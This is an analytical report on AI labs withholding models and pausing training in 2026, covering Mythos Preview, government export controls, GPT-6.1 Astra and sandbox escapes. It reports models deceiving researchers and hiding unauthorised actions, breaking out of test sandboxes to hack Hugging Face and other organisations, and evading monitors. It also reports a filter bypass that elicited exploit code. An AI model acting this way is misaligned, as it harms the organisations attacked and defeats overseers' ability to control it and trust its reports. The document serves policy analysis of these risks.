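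President Harry Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead in January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test. Oppenheimer's committee had advised against an all-out effort, and only two countries were likely to build the bomb soon. Both conditions favored restraint, but Truman believed that a Soviet hydrogen bomb would leave the United States at a serious disadvantage. When Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, he faced the same rival but had much less to fear from being the only one to stop. Two decisions by different presidents can't prove a rule, but they suggest that expert advice matters less than what a country expects to lose by stopping alone.

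On that measure, frontier AI looks more like the hydrogen bomb than like germ weapons. Companies already earn money from it, and governments want it for defence and economic growth. A country that gave up advanced AI altogether would have no substitute for it. Experts also disagree widely about the danger. An agreement is easier to negotiate because few companies can train a frontier model. But open-weight models are only months behind, so that advantage may be temporary.

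Governments mostly can't stop frontier AI research by withholding money, as they did with gain-of-function research, because private investors pay for it. But AI may be easier to control than germs in one respect, because a large training run needs a data centre full of specialised chips, whereas a laboratory can grow anthrax in equipment much like a vaccine factory's.

Asilomar is the closest precedent for a short AI pause. The biologists of 1974 also had a valuable technology and disagreed about its dangers, and they stopped long enough to write rules. But they mainly risked losing credit for a discovery, while an AI company may risk its whole business. They could also learn from journals whether a colleague had broken the pause, whereas an AI company can use a model internally without publishing anything.

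Restraint is easier when it covers one dangerous ability instead of the whole technology. Biologists who stopped working toward a mirror cell can still make mirror drugs. Similarly, a developer could leave detailed virus research out of a model's training data and still sell the model to schools, banks and most hospitals. It would lose some customers who study viruses and would have to check that the model had not learned the same things from other sources.

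## AI models kept from general release

In 2019, OpenAI held back an entire language model, GPT-2, because it worried that people would misuse it. By the autumn of 2026, developers more often sold a model but withheld one dangerous ability, usually skill at breaking into computers. The waits also became shorter, from nine months for the full release of GPT-2 to about two weeks for two of the 2026 models.

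### GPT-2, LaMDA and the first Claude

In February 2019, OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce convincing fake news. Nobody had yet misused it, so OpenAI based this fear on the quality of the model's writing. In November, at the end of the staged release, OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, though readers found the text convincing and extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. A detection program recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time.

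Two recent graduates had already published their own version of GPT-2 in August, using about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing to train it. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI released the original partly because alternatives were already available. No wave of machine-written fake news followed the copy, so GPT-2 was probably less dangerous than OpenAI had feared. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, had told the US Congress that staged release was a prototype for responsible norms. Most developers instead tested their models, added safeguards and then released them.

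Google and Anthropic were both keeping chatbots from general release when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021 but worried that a chatbot that made things up would damage its reputation. Anthropic had trained its first Claude earlier in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it.

ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months, and other companies hurried to release chatbots. In February 2023 Microsoft added an OpenAI chatbot to its Bing search engine, and the chatbot soon sent threatening messages to some users. Google announced its chatbot Bard the same week, with an advertisement that contained a factual error. Anthropic released Claude in March, after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

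Google's restraint was fragile because it rested largely on fear of embarrassment. Once millions of people had shown they would put up with a chatbot's mistakes, Google had much less reason to hold back. Anthropic's wait gave it some months of research and may have delayed the rush to release chatbots by as long, but waiting could not prevent the rush because one willing rival was enough to start it.

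### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic again withheld a model from the public on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It feared that attackers would use the model to find vulnerabilities (flaws an intruder can use) and write exploits (working attacks on those flaws). Anthropic (2026) claimed that AI models could now do both better than all but the most skilled people.

Its evidence was much stronger than OpenAI's had been in 2019. According to The Decoder, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that an automated tool had tested five million times. It also wrote a working attack on FreeBSD, another operating system, without human help.

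Anthropic reported these finds itself, but outsiders' results were broadly consistent with them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

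The defenders selected for Project Glasswing could use up to $100 million worth of the model for free. On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, subject to security checks. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

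A week later Anthropic itself put such a model on general sale. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* (2026) reports that the company launched two products built on the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, has filters that block requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic restricted it to trusted partners.

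The timing is a little odd, because anyone who relied on Anthropic's 2 June announcement would have expected a longer wait. Anthropic wrote then that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone. The release is compatible with that statement, since Fable 5's filters are meant to keep the hacking ability from the public. Anthropic also says it doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch, so the safeguards must already have been far along.

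### More flaws found than repaired

Glasswing was supposed to let defenders repair their software before attackers had similar models. Much of the software that everyone depends on is open source, meaning that anyone can read and reuse its code, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and gave these figures for serious flaws on 22 May:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
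|---|---|
| The model rated the flaw as serious | 6,202 |
| Security experts had checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| They confirmed that it was real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had repaired it | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported without a full check, because maintainers had asked for them directly.)

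Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of repairs. Maintainers normally have 90 days to repair a flaw before it becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some repairs are made without an announcement, so they are missing from the count. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average.

The number of repairs was still low after the 90 days. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for the security company VulnCheck, counted 202 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger on 8 September, out of 26,153 possible flaws of every severity. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a November count of 217 repairs out of 37,966. In the nine weeks between the counts, the project found nearly 12,000 more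 possible flaws and recorded 15 more repairs.

These counts leave out many of the repairs Anthropic's partners made to their own software, since Mozilla's 271 alone exceed the ledger's total. Microsoft, another partner, fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October update, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Its monthly updates used to fix about a hundred. Microsoft credits AI tools for the increase, though it could use models other than Mythos.

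Companies repair flaws faster largely because they employ the people who can change the code. Anthropic offers businesses a security tool that runs on its public models, and in the first three weeks customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to repair over 2,100 flaws. Opus 4.7 is weaker than Mythos Preview, but these customers were working on their own programs. This partly supports the case for speed, because defenders who can already repair their code may gain more from wide access to a fairly good model than from another company's access to the best one. Volunteers who have more reports than they can read gain little from either kind of access without more people or better tools for writing and testing repairs.

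Even a quick repair takes time to reach users. In the autumn an Anthropic researcher reported a flaw in Linux, the operating system on most web servers, that could let an attacker take over some machines without logging in. Hackaday reports that the repair changed four lines of code. The main Linux developers issued it in mid-October, but on 31 October two widely used versions of Linux, Ubuntu and Red Hat, were still vulnerable. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that accept the type of connection involved, and saw scans that seemed to be searching for the flaw. Hackaday knew of no mass attacks, but attackers can learn about a flaw by studying its repair, so the weeks before everyone installs it can be especially dangerous.

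### What the US government asked for

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government issued the order against foreign users that led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic says the government didn't explain the danger in its letter.

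According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic had already said that other models could find such flaws. When it tested whether other models could also write the exploit, every one it tried could, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

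If Anthropic is right, attackers could get elsewhere anything the shutdown took away. The government could still have worried that the filter had other gaps, which would matter because the model behind it was exceptionally good at hacking. But the public account of the evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic, so the government's judgement is hard to assess.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says the government lifted them after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most advanced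 models and their safeguards, tell them about serious bypasses, and provide computing power for government tests.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) observed that nobody had explained what Anthropic had changed to address the concern about foreign nationals. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, so the government had evidently dropped its demand on this point. In practice, it settled for a better filter and closer access for itself.

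In June the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, but did not order it to. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June telling agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which companies could give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models.

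OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reports that it went to 20 partners, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the government was approving access one customer at a time. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), describes a much smaller role for the government, saying only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part.

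OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, as Fortune noted, and it could lawfully have refused. But the same government had just shut down a rival's best models, so refusing would have looked risky. OpenAI complied but objected, writing that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps good tools from users and defenders. According to Fortune, the company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July with the government's approval, after talks with the commerce and treasury secretaries in which Altman said OpenAI had made many changes.

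Eighty days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said that Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, was competitive with it on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the broad release of GPT-5.6 13 days later. Defenders therefore had about three months with Mythos Preview before anyone could buy a rival of roughly similar skill.

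One benchmark doesn't show that the two models are equally capable. OpenAI reported that Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own in those tests. OpenAI also released Sol with filters, so an attacker who bought access would have had to get past them.

### Withholding the ability instead of the model

That result kept GPT-5.6 Sol below "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. In September OpenAI announced that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was its first model to reach that level. It began releasing Astra on 3 September anyway. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI planned to give the full ability only to a small group of testers.

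Like the halt on mirror bacteria, this restriction covers one dangerous ability, so it is easier to maintain than withholding the whole model. Its weakness is that anyone can open an account with Fable 5 or Astra and try to get past the filter by testing unusual requests. To use Mythos Preview, an attacker first had to get into a selected organisation or steal its access.

Anthropic says that it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to such tricks. It therefore sets its filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so that a small bypass reaches only those requests. A programmer who asks Fable 5 to check her own code for flaws may get an answer from a weaker model instead. A larger margin puts more of the restriction's burden on honest defenders who aren't listed as partners.

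An OpenAI test in October gives an idea of what these restrictions keep from the public. Hackaday reports that an unreleased model specialised in security, tested on Linux, produced 948 working attacks that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The run cost about $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 an attack. A hacking contest has paid $20,000 for one. Other people were also finding flaws of this type, and during the ten-day run they repaired more than 100 and publicly discussed about 300 more.

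Google launched Gemini 4 Argon, its new flagship, with restricted access on 30 September. The first users were security teams in its Fairwind programme, who received a version without the usual limits on hacking. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that these teams may not resell or share their access. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, Google was taking part in the government's voluntary scheme and using feedback from the first users to improve its safeguards. The security company Wiz used Argon to find a critical flaw that exposed personal data in software used by hospitals worldwide. Google said earlier frontier models had missed it.

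After a two-week wait, Google opened Argon in mid-October to developers, businesses and paying subscribers, but not to free users of its Gemini app, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Leaving out free users is probably a commercial choice, because a subscription doesn't make anyone less likely to misuse a model. The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* adds that Google planned to admit hundreds more organisations to Fairwind, so defenders keep an ability that paying customers don't get.

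### A model that exceeded its instructions

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in tests, whereas the other restrictions of 2026 were mainly about what users might do. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that, in those tests, the model didn't always follow instructions, took actions beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October as a model that could do more work without human help.

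Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and gave no new date. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways, such as being less inclined to avoid tasks, but fell short in staying within its authority and in telling users accurately what it had done. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a separate New York Times report that the model had failed to meet OpenAI's safety standards.

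Giving such a model only to trusted users would have helped much less than it did with Mythos Preview, because the model could do harm even when its user was honest. A bank that asked it to tidy records could find that it had opened accounts without permission and left this out of its report. A complete stop is therefore easier to justify here than for a model whose main danger is misuse by criminals.

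The evidence was also fairly reliable. A model that can detect tests may behave well only during them, but bad behaviour is hard to explain away. However, shelving GPT-6.1 cost OpenAI less than shelving its only new model would have, because it could still sell GPT-6 Astra, launched a few weeks earlier, and two smaller models launched the week before.

### How the decisions compare

| Model | Main fear | Who had access meanwhile | Wait for wider release | Position at the end of November 2026 |
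|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Fake news | Anyone, to the smaller versions | 9 months | Weights public since 2019 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking | About 50 organisations at first | 9 weeks, until Fable 5 | Newer model, Fable 5.2, on general sale |
| Fable 5, after the order | A bypass of its filters | Nobody outside the government's later exceptions for Mythos 5 | 19 days | Replaced by newer versions |
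| GPT-5.6 | Hacking | 20 partners | 13 days | Released to the public in July |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hacking | A small group, to the full ability | None for the filtered version | On sale, with advanced hacking blocked |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeding its authority and hiding it | OpenAI | No date | Shelved |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Hacking and other misuse | Selected defenders and partners | 2 weeks | Open to paying users |

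A two-week wait can do little to make the world's software more secure, because maintainers need about that long to fix one serious flaw after they receive the report, and users then have to install the fix. Two weeks is long enough to find mistakes in a filter, which is how OpenAI and Google said they were using the time. Mythos Preview's nine-week wait, plus the time before rivals caught up, let well-staffed companies fix many flaws.

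### Whether "too dangerous to release" is advertising

Critics called GPT-2's delay a publicity stunt in 2019. In 2026 Altman similarly dismissed Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing", according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site relaying a TechCrunch report. Days later OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model with looser limits on security work, only to vetted security teams.

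OpenAI's change of practice doesn't prove that Anthropic was sincere, since a company might also copy a rival's successful advertising. More useful questions are whether the danger was real and what Anthropic gave up.

Mythos Preview could certainly do most of what Anthropic claimed. Mozilla wouldn't have repaired 271 flaws if they weren't real, and the British institute ran its own tests. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, had also noticed a change before Anthropic's announcement. He said AI-written reports of flaws had been mostly junk until about a month earlier, when they suddenly became good.

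Anthropic's numbers still can't be taken at face value, and a count of flaws is a poor measure of danger. Of the open-source flaws that the model rated as serious and experts checked, only 62% were both real and serious. Most flaws also never lead to a known attack. Microsoft has announced more than 4,000 this year, and by late October the US government had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its list of those that attackers were using. This doesn't make the model harmless, because an attacker may need only one flaw.

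Anthropic lost nine weeks of general sales but gained publicity and close ties with some of the world's largest companies. Once their free allowance ran out, partners would pay about three times what Anthropic now charges the public for Claude Fable 5.2. Nobody outside the company can say whether it gained more than it lost. The charge of advertising therefore fails if it means that Anthropic invented the danger, but the company's motive remains uncertain.

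GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest case to explain as advertising, because OpenAI had to admit that its newest model was less honest about its own actions than the one before. Advertising is a more plausible explanation for Argon, since a launch "for defenders first" makes a product seem powerful and a two-week delay did Google little harm. Such a short wait is weak evidence of how seriously a company takes the danger, but it doesn't mean the safeguards were fake.

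### An advantage that others cannot check

Restricting access also protects some organisations before others. Glasswing's named partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. A small bank competing with JPMorganChase could not use the model to search its own systems for security flaws. Propelex (2026), a technology vendor, complained early on that healthcare systems, central banks and operators of critical infrastructure were outside the programme.

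Anthropic can reply that a repair in shared software protects everybody who uses it, and it partly addressed the complaint in the June expansion by inviting companies that supply hospitals and utilities. But repairs to shared software don't fix flaws in software that a company writes only for itself. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, while a rival without access had to look for flaws in its own systems by other means.

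The part of the criticism about checking is stronger. Anthropic said in May that its public ledger would track progress over time, but Garrity found that the company didn't update it until early September. Even then, it listed only about a tenth of the possible flaws Anthropic said it had discovered. Companies need to keep unrepaired flaws secret because a public list would guide attackers, but they don't need to hide the totals or their rules for choosing partners. An independent auditor could check both without publishing any flaws.

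Governments raise a further problem, because some break into computers as well as defend them. The US National Security Agency once kept a flaw in Windows secret for its own use. The tool it built to exploit the flaw leaked in 2017, and within weeks criminals had used it to disrupt hospitals across Britain. An outsider can't tell whether a government with early access to a powerful model is reporting every flaw it finds or keeping some secret.

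The same goes for the choice of GPT-5.6's first 20 customers. Officials may have picked the organisations that most needed protection, or those with good connections in Washington, and rejected applicants had no published standard to appeal to. In April, *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, highlighted a TIME article on who should govern such access. The article covered Mythos and GPT-Rosalind, a restricted OpenAI model for biology.

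OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that went through the government's process in June, both asked for a more consistent one. OpenAI wanted a repeatable procedure for future releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with transparent rules that apply equally to every leading developer. A published standard would let a small bank or a foreign hospital see why it had been refused access. Developers would also find it harder to present a list of favoured customers as a safety measure.

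## Slowing training and internal use

Anthropic's staff used an early version of Mythos Preview before the company offered the model to anyone else. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, reports that Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. Most customers had no access to the model in those months, but Anthropic could still use it to help build the next one.

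Suppose a company finishes a model in March but doesn't release it until September. If the model makes the company's researchers 25% faster, they will do seven and a half months' work in those six months, and their next model will be ready about six weeks sooner than if they hadn't used the new one. They may work faster than they would have after a release, because chips that would have served customers are free for experiments. Withholding a model from customers limits misuse, but a company that wants to slow the growth of capability has to slow its training or limit its own use of its models.

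In September, Altman said that AI companies' earlier safety frameworks dealt mainly with releasing finished models, not with what happens during development, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

### AI that helps to build its successor

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help build the next ones. Many writers reserve the term for the full version, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He thinks today's models can't do it but models may be able to soon.

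AI development is already partly automated. According to Fudan University's summary of Anthropic's figures, by May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, up from less than 10% before early 2025. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. Research also depends on having chips for experiments and good judgement about which ones to run, so eight times as much code doesn't mean research was going eight times as fast.

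METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has better evidence about speed. At Anthropic's invitation, its researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff. According to the Associated Press, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. They believed help from AI was a large part of the reason. If they are right, safety researchers have about half as long to study each advance before the next one arrives.

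### OpenAI's halts

In July 2026 OpenAI paused its internal use of a new model that could pursue a goal for a very long time. OpenAI wrote that earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside it. The persistence that made the model harder to contain also made it a good researcher. In an internal test, it had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it improved the training method by devising a better schedule for reducing the size of the adjustments as training went on.

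That month OpenAI's models also broke out of a controlled test and hacked the company Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models broke into four other services. The attack began during OpenAI's own testing, so restrictions on customers would not have prevented it.

OpenAI responded by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that could run code or use tools with internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company later restored a safer, more limited way of running code and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume.

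OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, but only for its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The company used the time to secure its research environments, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. It first wanted to use smaller runs and tests to see how models behaved, check that its safeguards worked and collect more evidence of alignment. The hold ended on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* describes Astra as the planned product of this run. That is probably a mistake, since OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra only six days after the hold ended.

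OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes these measures to both the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's Critical level of cyber risk. On 18 August much of the work on Astra was still waiting for OpenAI to move it to more secure systems, and the company was moving safety and alignment work first. OpenAI also expects staff to pause whatever the model is doing if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious security violation is false.

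These changes did not prevent another escape. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, so the stop began on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, which may be a misprint for the 20th.

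During the stop, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. Before resuming, OpenAI repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and barred internet access during frontier training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

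In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

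The September stop is good evidence that even 11 days can be useful, because OpenAI found and closed real ways out of its systems. But OpenAI had also spent the August pause looking for weaknesses, and a model still escaped a few weeks later. In both cases the company decided when it had done enough. Altman says OpenAI now writes a "safety case" before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. A safety case is an explicit argument, with evidence, that going ahead is safe enough. Outsiders could judge a restart much better if they could read it.

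### Anthropic's summer pause and its November measures

Anthropic had similar trouble. In late July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' computer systems during testing. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reported that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. This pause was narrower than OpenAI's because training in other environments could continue.

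The measures that Amodei announced on 30 November go further. The delay to pretraining, from November to January, will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. Scripps News reports that Anthropic is moving technical staff to safety, security and alignment during the delay. Anthropic is also setting up computing systems that should make the model's weights harder to steal. These systems are a good reason to wait, because improving security after a theft won't recover the weights.

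Anthropic had made this decision by 26 October, when it filed the prospectus for its share sale. The prospectus said the company had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership. But Tech Trenches also acknowledges that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the filing makes it more likely that the delay is real.

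Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. This protects the public from some of the dangers of those models, but it doesn't by itself slow Anthropic's research.

The measure that deals most directly with recursive self-improvement is the 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help build its successors. Anthropic may still use the model straight away for alignment, security and other safety work. Amodei compares such a wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running out of control. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

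The wait does little to protect against a model that might break out, because a new model doing safety research is still running on Anthropic's computers. Even if the 14-day rule had been in force when an early version of Mythos Preview got out of its sandbox, staff could have been running the model for safety work.

Anthropic continued much of its ordinary business. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, when it was already calling for the industry to slow down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The measures do not stop it from selling these models or using them to write code and run experiments.

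### What slowing has cost

Both companies say that slowing down has been expensive, but neither has published a total. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the September stop came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", which did not know what standards its rivals were applying. The August and September stops in reinforcement learning lasted about 25 days in total, though neither stopped all of the company's research. OpenAI does give one figure, for an expense that will continue long after the pauses. It estimated in August that the new monitoring would add 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

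In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning shows that a loss is possible but not how large it would be. If, for example, the next model would bring in $20 billion in its first year, a six-week delay would postpone about $2.3 billion of revenue. Anthropic would eventually collect most of that money if customers waited, but not if they moved to a rival.

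Amodei says the earlier delay of Mythos probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", and that Anthropic has often given up revenue for the sake of its mission. thezvi accepts that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that outside pressure has sometimes forced it to act. The government's order to shut off Fable 5 is one example, so the revenue lost in those weeks shouldn't count as a voluntary sacrifice.

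Google kept releasing models while Anthropic was delaying its own. It released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker reports that Google says the last of these, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Even without the delay, Anthropic's new model could not have competed with Neon in November, because its pretraining would only just have begun, and pretraining alone can take months. If Anthropic loses customers because of the delay, the loss should show in 2027.

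Even then, a few days' figures could mislead. Many developers try a new model in the week it appears, so a jump in its share of usage doesn't mean they will keep paying for it. Comparing several months of revenue would be better.

The stock market is an equally poor guide. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, which could mean that investors thought the delay would cost the company little or even benefit it. But funds that track MSCI's global share indexes had to buy the shares because MSCI was adding Anthropic to those indexes at the end of that day. The price had also been volatile. Anthropic reached a value of $2 trillion on 19 November, its first day of trading, and was worth about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month.

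### Whether six weeks or 14 days can matter

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, six weeks would be almost half its lead. METR's estimate helps his case, because if Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as it did a year ago, a complete six-week stop would hold back as much progress as a 12-week stop would have then.

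But the delay is not a complete stop, and Lifland's estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days assumes that other research continues. If he is right, starting a new model six weeks late would also take much less than six weeks off Anthropic's lead, because the company would keep improving its existing models. The delay therefore can't slow capabilities much without also slowing Anthropic's progress.

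The delay could be worthwhile even if it slowed progress by only a few days, because its benefits depend on what Anthropic finishes by January. Anthropic will have more secure computers before the new weights exist, and its researchers can improve their training plan before they start.

The 14-day wait slows research only by the difference between the new model and the old one, because researchers can keep using the old one. Suppose the new model would make research 25% faster. In 14 days with the old model, they do work that would have taken 11.2 days with the new one, so they lose 2.8 days. The loss grows as each new model becomes a better researcher:

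| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old one | Research time lost in a 14-day wait |
|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 2.8 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days |
| 10 times as fast | 12.6 days |

A company that trained four such models a year, each making research 25% faster than the last, would lose only about 11 days, or 3% of the year. It would lose more if each model sped up research by much more than that. Under this rule, capability research can never go faster than it could with the models available two weeks earlier, so a sudden acceleration would take longer and people would have more time to notice it. This is a sensible way to slow research, though two weeks may be too short for people to understand what they notice.

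During OpenAI's 11-day stop, its teams found software flaws and badly configured services, which suggests what a company might do with 14 days. People can search for such problems directly. It is much harder to discover whether a model secretly pursues the wrong goals, especially if it can detect when researchers are testing it, so a clean result after two weeks should reassure people more about the computer systems than about the model.

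Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The company alone decides when its security is good enough to start. It also decides what counts as safety work under the 14-day rule, and that line is hard to draw. If a new model writes a program that finds errors in training data, for example, the program may make the next model both safer and more capable.

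Anthropic's embedded evaluators could answer part of this objection. With access to the company's computing records, they could confirm when pretraining began and look for unauthorised uses of a new model during the wait. They would need very good access, and thezvi argues that AI companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Some defenders of these measures value them partly as a first step. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established", according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). On this view, a company that has delayed one training run has a better idea of how to delay another, and its rivals have an example to follow. This is plausible, but it depends on what the rivals do. Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI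 might slow down together with other laboratories, but that some might not agree.

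## Promises to pause and proposals for shared limits

OpenAI halted its training runs in September 2026 in response to an escape. A company can also say in advance what would make it stop. If it does so before spending heavily on a model, it has less reason to choose a convenient condition, and outsiders can later check whether it kept its promise.

### How a conditional promise works

The company names a capability threshold and chooses a test for whether a model has reached it. It then specifies the safeguard such a model needs and promises to stop if the safeguard is missing.

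Suppose a company fears that its next model could help a biology student make a dangerous virus. It promises to test whether students plan laboratory work much better with the model than with a search engine. If they do, it will not release the model until its filters block 99% of requests for such help. The students do twice as well with the model, and the filters block only 90%. The company now has to delay the release, even if many customers are waiting.

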